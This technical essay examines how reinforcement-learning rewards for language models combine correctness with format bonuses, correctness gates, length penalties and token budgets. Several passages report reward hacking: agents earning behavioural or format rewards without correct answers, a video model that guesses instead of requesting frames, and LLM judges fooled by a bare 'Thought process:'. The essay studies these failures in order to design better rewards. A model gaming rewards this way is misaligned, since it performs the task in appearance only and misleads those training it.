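An outcome reward can teach a model to use a search engine if the model already searches in some rollouts and those rollouts are more often correct. If it searches in only 1% of rollouts, 92% of groups of eight contain no search, by the same calculation as for correct answers, and those groups provide no comparison between searching and not searching. Cursor saw a related problem during training, in which its model could stop using any tool except the terminal. Cursor says it occasionally adds behaviour rewards when it notices habits like this.

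*LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a search agent a small bonus for tool calls, because the agent may have to phrase a query several ways before it finds the evidence. Each call adds 0.005, up to 0.15, and the total bonus is multiplied by the answer's score. Twenty calls therefore add 0.10 to an answer that scores 1 and nothing to one that scores 0.

*Long-MDR* (2026), also about research agents, instead penalises unsuccessful attempts that stop after very few tool interactions. The total reward can't fall below zero, so the penalty lowers the reward only if the failed attempt has earned partial credit or a bonus for finishing. Otherwise, the attempt scores 0 whether or not the agent searched.

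Under either design, if no rollout in a group uses the search tool, the bonus is zero for all of them. The bonus can therefore only strengthen a tendency to search that the model already has, from earlier training or from its instructions.

### What developers disclose

Many developers combine several of these terms:

| Report | Auxiliary terms | How the developer applies them |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Format; language consistency; learned preference scores for general questions | Language score added without requiring a correct answer |
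| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | Length penalty; rewards for behaviour and communication | Each further unit of length costs less than the one before |
| *Apriel-Reasoner* | Length penalty near the token limit | Weaker on difficult problems; full penalty if the limit cuts off the response |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Length penalty; model-based scores for tasks that are hard to verify | Different length penalty for each reasoning mode |
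| *Athena-Brain Technical Report* | Token-budget reward | Maximum of 16,000 tokens per rollout in general training |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Length penalty; quality scores; penalties for format and tool-call errors | Length penalty and quality scores only for successful rollouts |
| *LexiHorizon* | Search bonus; penalties for malformed or repetitive responses | Search bonus only if the answer earns credit |
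| *Long-MDR* | Completion bonus; behavioural penalties | Penalty for stopping early only on unsuccessful attempts |
| *K2-Horizon* | Tool-call penalty | All rollouts for knowledge work; only correct ones for tool use and search |

Length penalties or token budgets are the most common addition in the nine reports, appearing in five. The list includes only developers who describe their rewards, so it can't show how common these penalties and budgets are among all developers.

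The use of a reward term also doesn't show that it helped. Most of these reports don't compare a run that includes the term with an otherwise identical run that leaves it out. A developer may have changed the data, the model and the algorithm at the same time, and a published recipe rarely lists the rewards the developer tried and dropped. A term may also have stopped mattering early in training, as a format reward does once every rollout earns it.

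The existing comparisons address narrower questions. DeepSeek isolated its language reward, but on a much smaller model than R1. The Athena-Brain experiment varied the token limit but kept the budget reward in every run, so it can't separate the reward's effect from the limit's. Xiaomi says its length penalty improves generalisation, but the comparison it describes in detail tests the quality grading.

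## The view that extra rewards should depend on a correct answer

A developer can accept that an outcome reward leaves things out and still give auxiliary rewards for those things only when the answer is correct. On this view, a tidy layout, a short trace or a well-chosen search has value only as part of a successful attempt.

Verma reached this position after a failed run. The reward for a search agent was the sum of five terms: credit for a correct answer, credit for basing the answer on retrieved text, and penalties for excessive tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, while accuracy on held-out questions had dropped from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. Verma concluded that the agent could score well on the behavioural terms without answering correctly, and that new weights would only change which easy term it exploited.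 This was a single small run, but Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, make a similar argument from other experiments. They argue that when one objective is much easier than another, a model tends to maximise the easier one first unless the developer drastically cuts that objective's weight.

### Ways of combining rewards

Let c be the correctness reward, which is 1 or 0, let a be an auxiliary score between 0 and 1, and let w be its weight. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

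reward = c + w × a

A wrong answer can earn up to w. The developer must also calibrate a weight for each added term, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, a 2026 review of these training methods, warns that too large a weight can displace the main goal. A term's weight doesn't reliably show how much influence it has. GRPO responds only to differences between rollouts, so a term that varies a lot can dominate one that barely varies, even with a smaller weight.

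Some developers choose the weights so that every right answer scores above every wrong one, which is called strict ordering. Any w below 1 achieves this in the sum above. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a study of self-correction in Korean, uses +2 or −2 for the answer and +1 or −1 for the format, so a right answer in the wrong format scores 1 and still beats a wrong answer in the right format, which scores −1. *Cliff* (2026) derives a limit for the coefficient of a process-based reward. Keeping the coefficient below the length of the correct rollouts divided by the maximum length is sufficient in most conditions. If correct rollouts run to 2,000 tokens and the maximum is 8,000, the limit is 0.25.

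Strict ordering doesn't guarantee that a right answer becomes more likely. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that a correct rollout can get a negative advantage under a combined reward. Under the Korean scheme, for example, a group of eight answers might contain six that are right and well formatted (3 points each), one that is right but badly formatted (1 point), and one that is wrong and badly formatted (−3 points). The mean and standard deviation are both 2, so the right but badly formatted answer gets an advantage of −0.5, and the optimiser makes it less likely.

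Scoring every correct answer above every wrong one does not prevent collapse either. In a comparison run in *OrderGrad* (2026), the reward was correctness minus 0.2 × length ÷ 3,072, where 3,072 was the maximum length in tokens. Correct answers therefore scored at least 0.8 and wrong ones at most 0, but GRPO training on this reward still performed poorly and its outputs collapsed.

Multiplication removes the payment for wrong answers altogether:

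reward = c × a

*HaPRL* (2026) uses this product to train an agent that answers questions about images by searching for evidence. One model judges whether the answer is right. If it is, a second judge scores how well the agent gathered its evidence, and that score becomes the reward. The drawback is that a right answer with a process score of 0.2 is worth only 0.2, so a mistake by the second judge can wipe out most of the reward for being correct. A gated bonus avoids this by leaving the correctness reward whole:

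reward = c + w × c × a

A right answer now earns at least 1, and a wrong one earns nothing.

Liu, Dong and colleagues generalize the gate to a threshold, so that a rollout earns reward k only if reward l reaches a level t. When correctness is either 1 or 0, this is the ordinary gate. The choice of t matters when correctness can fall between 0 and 1, as with the share of tests a program passes. In their coding experiments, a program earned the reward for brevity only if it passed every test. With t at 0.5, a short program that failed half its tests would have earned it too.

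Verma prefers a smooth gate, which multiplies the auxiliary terms by F1 × sigmoid(F1). Here F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer, and sigmoid(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). The factor rises from 0 when F1 is 0 to about 0.17 when F1 is 0.3 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. GRPO uses only the value of the reward and never differentiates the reward function, so it does not need the differentiability that Verma gives as a reason for the smooth gate. The smooth gate does give nearly right answers some auxiliary reward, but only if the verifier gives graded scores.

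A penalty-only term subtracts points for bad behaviour and never adds any for good behaviour. Under GRPO, subtracting 0.1 for a bad layout has the same effect as adding 0.1 for a good one, because adding the same constant to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. The two differ only if something limits the penalty, such as a rule that the total can't fall below zero.

The weights can also change during training. Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to give partial answers while working on a problem. A rollout earned credit for correct partial answers only if its final answer was right, its format was valid, and accuracy on the current batch had not fallen by more than a small margin since the previous batch. They describe the batch condition as a way to introduce the extra reward gradually,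 but in practice the reward applied mostly early in training. Compared with giving no credit for partial answers, conditional credit made a small model more accurate and unconditional credit made it less accurate.

### Four kinds of answer

The effects of the main designs are easiest to see when the auxiliary reward is for format. An answer can be right or wrong, and well or badly formatted. The last column gives the GRPO advantages in a group of eight wrong answers, four of them well formatted.

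| Rule | Right, well formatted | Right, badly formatted | Wrong, well formatted | Wrong, badly formatted | All eight wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 / −1 |
| Correctness reward only if the format is right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all 0 |
| The same, plus 0.1 for format whatever the answer | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | +1 / −1 |
| Format bonus of 0.1 only if the answer is right | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | all 0 |

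When every answer is wrong, a model trained with the equal-weight sum learns only the format, and it does so by becoming more likely to produce four wrong answers. The third rule has the same effect, although its format reward is ten times smaller. Under the second and fourth rules, the model learns nothing from the group.

In a group with two answers for each combination of correctness and format, the advantage of a right but badly formatted answer depends on the reward rule. Under the equal-weight sum, it is 0, the same as for a wrong answer in the right format. When the correctness reward requires the right format, it is −0.58, the same as for both kinds of wrong answer. When the format bonus requires a right answer, it is +0.90, compared with +1.09 for a right answer in the right format and −1.00 for each wrong answer.

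If all eight answers are right and half are well formatted, every rule in the table gives +1 to the well-formatted answers and −1 to the others.

### Two directions of gating

The second and fourth rules are both gates, and accounts of gated rewards often treat them as the same. The second gives the correctness reward only if the format is right, while the fourth gives the format bonus only if the answer is right. A pure product such as *HaPRL*'s obscures this difference because either factor can reduce the whole reward to zero.

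Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used the third rule. Their model earned 0.1 for putting its reasoning and answer in the required tags, and another 1 if the answer was also right. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) has a similar rule, but its format reward can reach 1, so a wrong answer in perfect tags can score 1 while a right answer without any tags scores 0. Both systems give the format reward even when the answer is wrong. Sarangi and Salam's algorithm normalises rewards over the whole batch instead of within each group, so the 0.1 would not be amplified just because all the answers to one problem were wrong.

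The reward for a correct answer can also depend on length. *DLER* (2025) describes a simple truncation penalty that sets the reward to zero for any response over a fixed limit, even a correct one. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that multiplies the answer reward by a format penalty, so a bad layout can reduce the reward for a right answer, but applies its length penalty only to correct responses.

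Requiring the right format before rewarding a correct answer can leave a model with very little to learn from at the start. Suppose it solves a problem 20% of the time and uses the right format 10% of the time, independently. Only 2% of its rollouts earn the correctness reward, and 85% of groups of eight contain no rewarded rollout. If the verifier could also read badly formatted answers, only 17% of groups would contain none. This helps explain why a developer might add a small format reward for wrong answers, as Sarangi and Salam did. With that reward, the model can learn the tags before it learns to solve the problems.

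A strict format condition makes sense when other software can't use a badly formatted answer, as with a tool call that won't run. It is harder to justify for a preference such as brevity or a particular style of explanation, since the model loses the whole reward only because its solution was longer or plainer than the developer wanted.

### Objections to a correctness gate

A correctness gate does not help on problems the model never solves, because no rollout earns the bonus. Verma accepts this and presents the gate as a remedy for reward hacking, for use once the model succeeds at least sometimes. Before that point, Verma recommends supervised examples, partial credit or easier problems.

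For agents that carry out long tasks, such as filling in forms on a website, Verma proposes gating only some of the terms. Rewards for valid tool calls and safe behaviour, and penalties for repeating the same action, apply to every attempt. Rewards for progress require a check on the state of the task. For a form, a program must confirm that it contains the correct values, because clicking on the fields doesn't show that they were filled in correctly. Rewards for efficiency require progress or success. Applying the penalties to every attempt also fixes a weakness in Verma's earlier formula, which gated the penalties along with the rewards. Under that formula, an agent that made twenty pointless searches and then failed completely received no penalty for the searches.

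When every attempt fails, the reward terms that apply to all attempts bring back the problem the gate was meant to solve. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images and text, makes the same compromise by gating its process reward but giving 0.10 for the right format regardless of the answer. The risk is smaller for a term that every attempt soon satisfies, because it then stops mattering. Xie and colleagues found that their format reward levelled off long before accuracy did. A reward for brevity may never level off, since a model can usually make a response even shorter.

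Another objection is that the gate extends the verifier's errors to the extra rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as difficult to hack when the verifier is trustworthy, and the same condition applies to a gate. A rollout earns both the bonus and the correctness reward if the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and loses both if it rejects a right one. In *StructReward*, a perfect response scores about 1.21, and 1.11 of that depends on the answer being marked correct. Without the gate, only 0.25 would depend on it.

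The error can affect a whole group when the gate isn't a real verifier, as with the majority vote that Gwak and Ritter used. If all eight rollouts agree on the same wrong answer, they all pass, and the bonus then favors some wrong rollouts over others. Defenders of gating can rightly reply that an outcome reward based on the same faulty check would also be misleading, but in this unanimous group that reward alone would have left the model unchanged, because every rollout would have received the same score.

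A large gated bonus can favour a less accurate way of working, even though no wrong answer earns it. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus of w if it is brief. Before normalisation, the brief approach earns its success rate × (1 + w) on average. With w at 0.1, it earns more than the long approach if it succeeds more than 91% as often. With w at 1, it needs to succeed only a little more than half as often. Gating is still much safer than adding the bonus whether or not the answer is correct. On a problem that the long approach solves 10% of the time, an ungated bonus of 0.1 would give brief answers that are always wrong the same average reward as the long approach.

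A correctness gate still ranks right answers by the auxiliary term. When every answer in a group is right, only that term separates them, and GRPO's normalisation can turn small differences in it into large differences in advantage. *HaPRL* treats this ranking as the purpose of the design, since the process score is meant to favour answers based on good evidence over lucky guesses. The ranking is harder to defend if the term measures only length, or if the difference between a judge's scores of 0.80 and 0.81 is only noise.

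It is unclear which rankings help a model learn. Besides their bonus for a particular pattern of uncertainty, Gwak and Ritter tested a bonus for confidence. They first had a separate model rate correct solutions from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Against a randomly chosen correct solution, the one with the highest confidence score won more often than it lost, by 13.2 percentage points, while the one chosen by the uncertainty pattern lost more often than it won, by 7.7 points. Yet in training, the confidence bonus raised average accuracy by 2.03 points, almost the same as the uncertainty bonus. To find out whether such a ranking carries useful information, Gwak and Ritter suggest shuffling the bonuses among the rollouts that pass the gate. This would keep the group's set of rewards and advantages the same but remove their connection to the reasoning.

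## Do format bonuses teach anything beyond format?

A format reward takes little compute, because a program only has to search the response for the required tags. This search can't establish whether the text between the tags is reasoning. Models trained with format rewards often score higher on mathematics tests. They may have learned to reason better, or they may have reasoned just as well before this training but put their answers where the verifier couldn't find them.

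### How the code checks a layout

Most format rewards take one of two forms. An all-or-nothing reward is given only if the whole response matches a pattern, such as a pair of reasoning tags followed by a pair of answer tags, with any text inside each pair. A per-tag reward counts the tags separately. Open-R1, an open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1 led by Hugging Face, includes a function that adds 0.25 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once. This gives the model something to learn from before it has mastered the whole layout.

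Both forms accept responses that they shouldn't. In pattern-matching code, the pattern for "any text" often matches an empty string, so an empty reasoning block passes. The per-tag count also ignores the order of the tags, so tags in the wrong order can pass.

| Response | All-or-nothing | 0.25 per tag |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and right answer in the right tags | 1 | 1 |
| Reasoning and wrong answer in the right tags | 1 | 1 |
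| Empty reasoning block, then a guess in answer tags | 1 | 1 |
| All four tags, in the wrong order | 0 | 1 |
| Right layout, but the last tag is missing | 0 | 0.75 |
| Right answer without any tags | 0 | 0 |

In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) used both forms at once. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Properly paired tags earned 3 points. Each of the four tags earned another 0.5 if it appeared exactly once and lost 1 point if it was missing or duplicated. An exactly right answer earned 3 points, a clearly wrong one lost 1.5, and one the program couldn't find lost 2.5.

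A response in the right layout therefore scores 8 if its answer is right and 3.5 if it is wrong. A response without tags scores −6.5 if the program can't find its answer, even if the answer is right. Until the model has learned the layout, its reward depends far more on format than on arithmetic.

### Gains from rewarding the layout alone

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much a format reward can do on its own. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. In one run they rewarded correct answers. In another they gave a reward of 1 to every response in the right format, even if the answer was wrong, and used algebra software to check that the mathematics was well formed.

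The format-only run and the run with the correctness reward improved together for the first 15 steps, which produced more than 85% of the total improvement. The format-only run then barely improved, even after 100 steps. Average accuracy on three competition benchmarks rose from 36.6% to 51.6% with the format reward and to 53.0% with the correctness reward.

The 15-point gain from a reward that ignores the answer is less remarkable given that the original model had a formatting problem. Early in training, its responses were often repetitive, with one answer box after another, for example, but this stopped within 15 steps.

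Xin and colleagues also sampled 64 responses to each problem in MATH500 and recorded what share were correct and what share were well formatted. Dividing the first share by the second, as in the last column below, helps to separate better reasoning from readable answers. If the verifier can only mark a well-formatted response as correct, this ratio is the share of well-formatted responses that were correct.

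| Training | Well formatted | Correct | Correct among the well formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 61.7% | 70.7% |
| Format reward only | 96.3% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Correctness reward | 95.0% | 74.0% | 77.9% |

Format training raised the share of well-formatted responses by 9 points. If those extra responses were right as often as the well-formatted ones had been before training, they would add 6.4 points to accuracy. The actual gain was 8.4 points, so about three-quarters of it could come from answers that merely became readable. By the same calculation, better formatting could account for less than half of the gain from the correctness reward (5.4 of 12.3 points).

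Neither reward did much to increase the range of problems the model could solve. Before training, the model solved 94.0% of the MATH500 problems at least once in 64 attempts. It solved 94.0% after format-only training and 94.4% after training on correctness. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model solved 19 at least once before training, 20 after format-only training and 22 after training on correctness. Xin and colleagues conclude that training brought out abilities the model already had.

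A model can also learn the format without a reinforcement-learning bonus. When Xin and colleagues trained the model to imitate its own well-formatted responses, accuracy on MATH500 reached 71.3%, slightly higher than with the format reward. Imitating worked solutions from a fixed dataset reduced accuracy to 51.3%. Developers who want to teach a format may therefore do better with examples the model wrote itself.

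Xin and colleagues also combined the format reward with a length reward, again without using the true answers. The length reward rose until a response reached half the maximum length and then fell, and a badly formatted response could not gain from it. This run averaged 56.8% on the three benchmarks, against 53.0% for the run that rewarded correctness. With a second training set, it scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 against 26.7% for the correctness reward, but that is a difference of 12 problems to 8, with one response to each problem. Any real advantage over the format-only run would have to come from the length reward, since both runs rewarded the same format.

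The choice of model makes these results harder to interpret. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. A format reward raised its accuracy on MATH500 by 13.8 points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points and rewards for matching wrong answers by 24.1, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on the true answers. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from the same spurious rewards.

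Shao and colleagues connect the difference to this Qwen model's habit of reasoning by writing code that it can't run. The share of responses with such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even with spurious rewards. If random rewards can improve a model this much, an improvement after format training is weak evidence that the format reward taught it anything. Xin and colleagues used only this model, and they too expect limited gains from base models with less latent ability.

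Ahmadi and colleagues provide more recent evidence from a Llama model, although they always rewarded correct answers as well. They compared models trained with further rewards added to the basic ones. With a strict parser, which reads an answer only inside the required tags, a model trained with three additional rewards scored 58.5% and the best model, trained with five, scored 66.0%. With a flexible parser, which looks for a number anywhere in the response, they scored 67.7% and 67.3%, so the best model's 7.5-point lead came entirely from putting answers in the right place.

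### When a well-formed guess earns more

A format reward can also make reasoning worse. He, Qu and colleagues (2025) found this in *FrameThinker*, when they trained a model to answer questions about long videos. The model starts with a few frames spread across the video. It can then request more frames from a particular stretch, look up the frame number for a given time, or give its final answer. He and colleagues first used 2,392 examples to teach it how to write these requests, then began reinforcement learning.

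When He and colleagues included a format reward about as large as the correctness reward, the model quickly stopped requesting frames. They attribute this to the risk of each request. The model could lose its whole reward if a request was malformed, but it reliably earned the format reward by answering immediately, even with a random guess.

An example with invented numbers shows how the size of the reward affects this choice. Suppose a guess is right 25% of the time and always well formed. If the model instead acts, by requesting frames, 40% of its attempts are malformed and earn nothing, and 60% of the well-formed ones are right. With a correctness reward of 1 and a format reward of f, the average rewards are:

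guessing = 0.25 + f

acting = 0.6 × (0.6 + f) = 0.36 + 0.6f

| Format reward | Guessing | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 0.275 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.96 |

Acting is more accurate overall, at 36% against 25%, but guessing earns more on average whenever the format reward exceeds 0.275. That threshold is the difference in accuracy divided by the difference in how often the response is well formed:

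largest safe format reward = (0.36 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.275

The threshold changes with the difficulty of the question and the model's skill. On a harder question, where a guess is right 5% of the time and a well-formed attempt with requests is right 10% of the time, acting succeeds 6% of the time overall, and the largest safe reward falls to 0.025. In the original example, a model that gets the format wrong in only 10% of its attempts could safely receive a format reward of up to 2.9. A large reward is therefore most dangerous early in training, and a model that stops making requests at that point gets no practice in making them properly.

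### Does a capped bonus prevent hacking?

A common defence of format rewards is that the model can't gain from hacking them if the bonus is smaller than the reward for a right answer. Kazakov and Javat (2026) make this argument in *Structure Over Scale* for a format bonus capped at 0.75, with a correctness reward of 1. They state that the cap ensures the optimiser "prioritizes correctness over mere template compliance".

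The video example contradicts this as a general rule, because with a format reward of 0.75, guessing is worth 1.00 and acting only 0.81. Under the cap, a right answer in the right format scores higher than any wrong answer, but the less accurate approach can still earn more on average if its answers are almost always well formed.

Kazakov and Javat's own reward has a further weakness. They capped the bonus but also added penalties, so a wrong answer could outscore a right one. A response earns 0.375 for a closing reasoning tag and another 0.375 for having some text after the reasoning block, and loses 0.3 for missing or unclosed tags. Their verifier can find a boxed answer without the tags, so an untagged right answer can still earn 1 point for correctness. If it earns neither bonus, it scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.70, while a wrong answer in the right layout scores 0.75. The format terms then differ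 by 1.05, more than the point for correctness.

These numbers show that the reward can favour a wrong answer, but not that a model learned to exploit it. Kazakov and Javat designed their experiments to compare ways of updating a model's weights, not different caps. With the same reward, accuracy on hard mathematics problems was 79.29% with one of the smallest adapters (small sets of added weights) and 4.7% with a much larger one of the same type. The cap didn't prevent that collapse, but the comparison is no evidence that the format reward caused it.

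A format reward weighted equally with the reward for a correct answer can also be harmless or useful. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, gave 1 point for a right answer and 1 for the right format while training models to solve mathematics problems in several languages. When they removed the format reward, the models more often skipped reasoning steps, added irrelevant text or repeated themselves. These problems were worst in languages with little training data, such as Thai and Swahili, and in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

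This result is compatible with the failure in *FrameThinker*. A video model that requests frames risks a format error that it could avoid by guessing. In Wu and colleagues' task, the model writes its reasoning as ordinary text and then marks the answer, so careful reasoning need not make a format error more likely. If careful reasoning and guessing are equally likely to produce a well-formed response, the format reward does not favour guessing.

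### Paying for things a program can count

Some rewards go beyond checking tags but still measure only surface features of the reasoning. Ahmadi and colleagues had Kimi K2, a large language model, write 50 reward functions over five rounds. They trained a model with each one added to the basic rewards for format and correctness, and showed Kimi K2 the rankings before the next round.

The highest-ranked function gives 3 points if the reasoning block has at least three non-empty lines, the same as the bonus for an exactly right answer. It gives 2 points for two lines and 1 for one. The score doesn't depend on what the lines contain, so three lines with only a full stop on each would get all 3 points. The second-ranked function rewards any arithmetic in the block, even if it is unrelated to the problem.

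The best model trained with a single additional reward reached 64.9% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for the basic rewards alone. Ahmadi and colleagues checked whether the line-counting reward had led to padding. The trained model wrote 6.13 lines on average, about twice as many as it needed for the full reward. Correct responses averaged 6.47 lines and wrong ones 5.51, and the correct responses also contained more arithmetic per line.

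This makes it unlikely that the model just produced three lines of filler. It doesn't show that the reward improved the reasoning, because a model may write more lines on problems it understands regardless of the reward. Ahmadi and colleagues also ranked the functions on the same 1,319 test questions used to report the results, which favours functions that did well by luck. Such luck could hardly produce a 21-point gain, but better-placed answers could account for part of it, as they did for the best model's lead over the one with three additional rewards.

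Other reward functions that judged the reasoning by surface features greatly reduced performance. One based on the length of the reasoning block lowered the F1 score, which here combines correct answers with readable ones, from 0.609 to 0.172. Another, meant to keep the answer out of the reasoning block, lowered it to 0.105. Ahmadi and colleagues blame strong penalties that applied whether or not the answer was right, which dominated training before the model had found any good way to respond. Adding together five functions drawn at random from the 50, including the most damaging one, lowered F1 to 0.047.

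When the verifier is a language model, layout alone can also lead it to mark a response correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes grading models that often accepted responses containing only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". These responses looked like the start of a solution but had no answer to compare with the reference. Removing or gating the format reward does not help in this case, because the grader gives the correctness reward for the layout.

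### Defences and a test that could settle the question

One defence is to require some content between the tags. Wu and colleagues give the format reward only if the reasoning has at least 100 characters, because a model might otherwise write almost nothing before its answer. Kazakov and Javat subtract 0.6 for an empty reasoning block. These rules stop the simplest exploit, but 100 characters is only a sentence or two, and a single word may be enough to avoid Kazakov and Javat's penalty. A higher minimum would force a model to write more filler to exploit the reward, but it would also penalise short solutions that are sufficient for easy problems.

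Another defence is to keep the bonus small. In *SATQuest*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on logic puzzles with a reward of 1 for a right answer and two format rewards weighted 0.05 each. The combined format reward of 0.1 is small enough to favour acting in the main video example, but four times too large for the harder question. Standard GRPO also cancels the benefit of a small weight when every answer in a group is wrong. Zhao and colleagues varied the puzzles and the notation but not the weights, so their results don't show whether 0.05 was a good choice.

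He and colleagues left out the format reward. Their software ends an attempt when the model makes an invalid request, so the outcome reward already discourages format errors, as it does with Yan and colleagues' summaries.

Wu and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence here against leaving out the format reward, but removing it took away both the incentive to use the layout and the 100-character minimum. The minimum alone might have prevented the skipped steps. Training one model with only the layout rule and another with only the minimum would separate their effects.

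To find out whether format rewards teach reasoning, a developer could train models from several families with four different rewards: random, format only, correctness only, and correctness plus format. Each version would need several runs, because a difference of a few problems could easily be due to chance. Every model would then be scored with both a strict parser and a flexible one. If format-only training beats random rewards under the strict parser but not the flexible one, it has taught the model where to put its answers. If it also beats random rewards under the flexible parser, including in models outside the Qwen family, it has improved the answers themselves.

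Testing the claim about capped bonuses requires a different experiment, on a task where the more accurate approach is also more likely to break the format. Before training, the developer can measure how often the model is correct and how often its output is well formed, both when it guesses and when it acts, and use these rates to calculate the largest safe bonus. Training runs with bonuses above and below this limit, all smaller than the correctness reward, would show whether the model stops acting when the bonus exceeds the limit. If it does, a cap equal to the correctness reward is too high.

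## How length penalties and token budgets are calculated

Reasoning traces tend to grow during training even when the extra text brings no benefit. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that responses kept getting longer even on easy questions that its model already answered correctly on the first rollout. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) rewarded two models only for correct answers. The responses grew until they reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell. A length penalty counteracts this growth by reducing the reward for longer responses.

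Most designs fit a formula from *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*:

reward = correctness reward + switch × length score

The length score depends on the number of tokens. The switch determines which answers it applies to, usually all of them or only the correct ones. The simplest length score is a fixed penalty per token. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) subtracts α × length ÷ maximum length, where α is a small weight. It penalizes wrong answers too, so that the model doesn't waste tokens on problems it can't solve. A fixed penalty per token doesn't adjust for how much reasoning a problem needs, and most other designs try to correct this.

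### Comparing answers to the same problem

Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 was an early example. The developer compared each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

*Kimi k1.5* (2025) gives each correct answer a length score, λ, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer gets λ if it is negative and 0 otherwise, so it can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. The developer multiplied this score by a weight and added it to the correctness reward, but only after an initial period without it, because the penalty could slow early training.

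The comparison adjusts to the problem, since 8,000 tokens may be short for a hard one. But the score depends only on where a response's length falls between the shortest and the longest. If the responses range from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens, the shortest still gets +0.5 and the longest −0.5. If one response is extremely long, all the others score close to +0.5.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, measure how unusual a length is among the correct answers to the same problem:

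reward for a correct answer = 1 − α × σ((length − mean) ÷ standard deviation)

A wrong answer gets 0. The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct answers, and σ is the sigmoid function, which stays between 0 and 1. With α at 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90. A correct answer one standard deviation shorter than average earns 0.95, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.85. A correct answer of any length earns at least 1 − α. Arora and Zanette tested values of α from 0.05 to 0.4.

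They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would cancel α in groups where every answer is correct.

*Think Right* (2025) describes a similar curve centred on the median length of the correct answers. Replacing the curve with a straight line reduced a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy below its starting level on all three test sets. A flatter curve also did worse than the original because it gave almost the same reward to answers of quite different lengths.

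*HAPO* (2025) records the length of the shortest correct answer so far to each problem and rewards the model for a shorter correct one. Unlike a group average, this record can't rise during training. If a lucky guess sets the record, a full solution may never be short enough to beat it.

### Budgets stated in the prompt

A developer may want users to choose how long the model thinks. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training problem, with a budget drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They first trained the model to hit the budget exactly:

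reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |budget − length|

Missing the budget by 1,000 tokens in either direction lowers the reward by 0.3, whether or not the answer is correct. A correct answer that misses by more than 3,333 tokens therefore receives a lower reward than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length. The penalty also encourages the model to use the whole budget on a problem it could solve in fewer tokens.

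After 700 training steps, Aggarwal and Welleck continued for another 120 with a reward that treats the budget as a maximum:

reward = correctness × clip(α × (budget − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly on budget earns 0.5, while shorter ones earn more and longer ones less. If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer earns the full 1 when it is 1,667 tokens under budget and nothing when it is 1,667 over. Because the reward declines gradually, a correct answer slightly over budget still scores higher than a wrong one.

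Large budgets complicate this method. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* reports that the reward fluctuated when the window grew from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, because random budgets covered the wider range too thinly. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with both of Aggarwal and Welleck's rewards but only five budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, to speed up learning.

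The reward can also tolerate small deviations from the token budget. One experiment in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reduced the permitted deviation from 600 tokens to 100 over the first 1,000 steps, which gave the model time to learn the task before the budget became strict.

A length reward may or may not penalize an answer for using less than its budget. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) compares a triangular reward, which peaks at the budget and falls to zero at no tokens and at twice the budget, with one that gives the full reward for any length up to the budget. With a budget of 87 tokens, responses averaged 135 tokens under the triangular reward and 94 under the other.

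### Penalties tied to the token limit

Some penalties leave answers of ordinary length alone. *DAPO* (2025) objects that failing every response cut off at the token limit adds noise to the reward, since the reasoning may be sound, and makes the penalty gradual instead. Up to 16,384 tokens there is no penalty. Over the next 4,096 tokens, it is:

penalty = (16,384 − length) ÷ 4,096

The penalty is −0.5 at 18,432 tokens and −1 at the limit of 20,480. Before the penalty, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer that ends right at the limit scores 0, which is still more than any wrong answer.

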